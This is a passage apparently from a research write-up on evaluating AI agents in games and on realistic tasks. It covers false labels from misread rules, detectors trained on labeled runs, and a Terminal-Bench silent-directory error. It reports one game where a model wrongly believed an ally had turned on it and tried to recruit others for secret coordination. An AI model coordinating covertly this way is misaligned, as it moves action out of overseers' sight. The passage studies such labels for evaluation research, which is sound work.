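They also found that a misunderstood rule can produce a false label. In one game, a model misread the number of players at a location as information about the score and decided that an ally had turned against it. The model then tried to recruit others for secret coordination. A judge could record this correctly, but the attempt would be weak evidence that the model tends to conspire when it understands its situation. Asking the model about the rules before or after the run would help identify such cases.

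Some failures, such as those caused by CAPTCHAs or outdated documentation, almost never arise in games. Designers can add imitations of these obstacles, but only of the ones they have thought of.

Games are better for finding out why a known failure happens or developing a detector that needs many labeled runs. Realistic tasks are better for discovering new failures, estimating how often a failure will affect users, and deciding whether an agent is ready for a particular job. Simulated websites and running games suit questions in between, such as whether an agent checks that a change has taken effect.

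A team can also combine games with software tasks. For example, to study the silent directory error in the git case from Terminal-Bench, researchers could build a text game in which some attempts to enter a room fail without a message, and compare it with a version that reports the failure. If agents made fewer mistakes with the message, the researchers could make the shell print the current directory after every command and test that change on held-out repository tasks.
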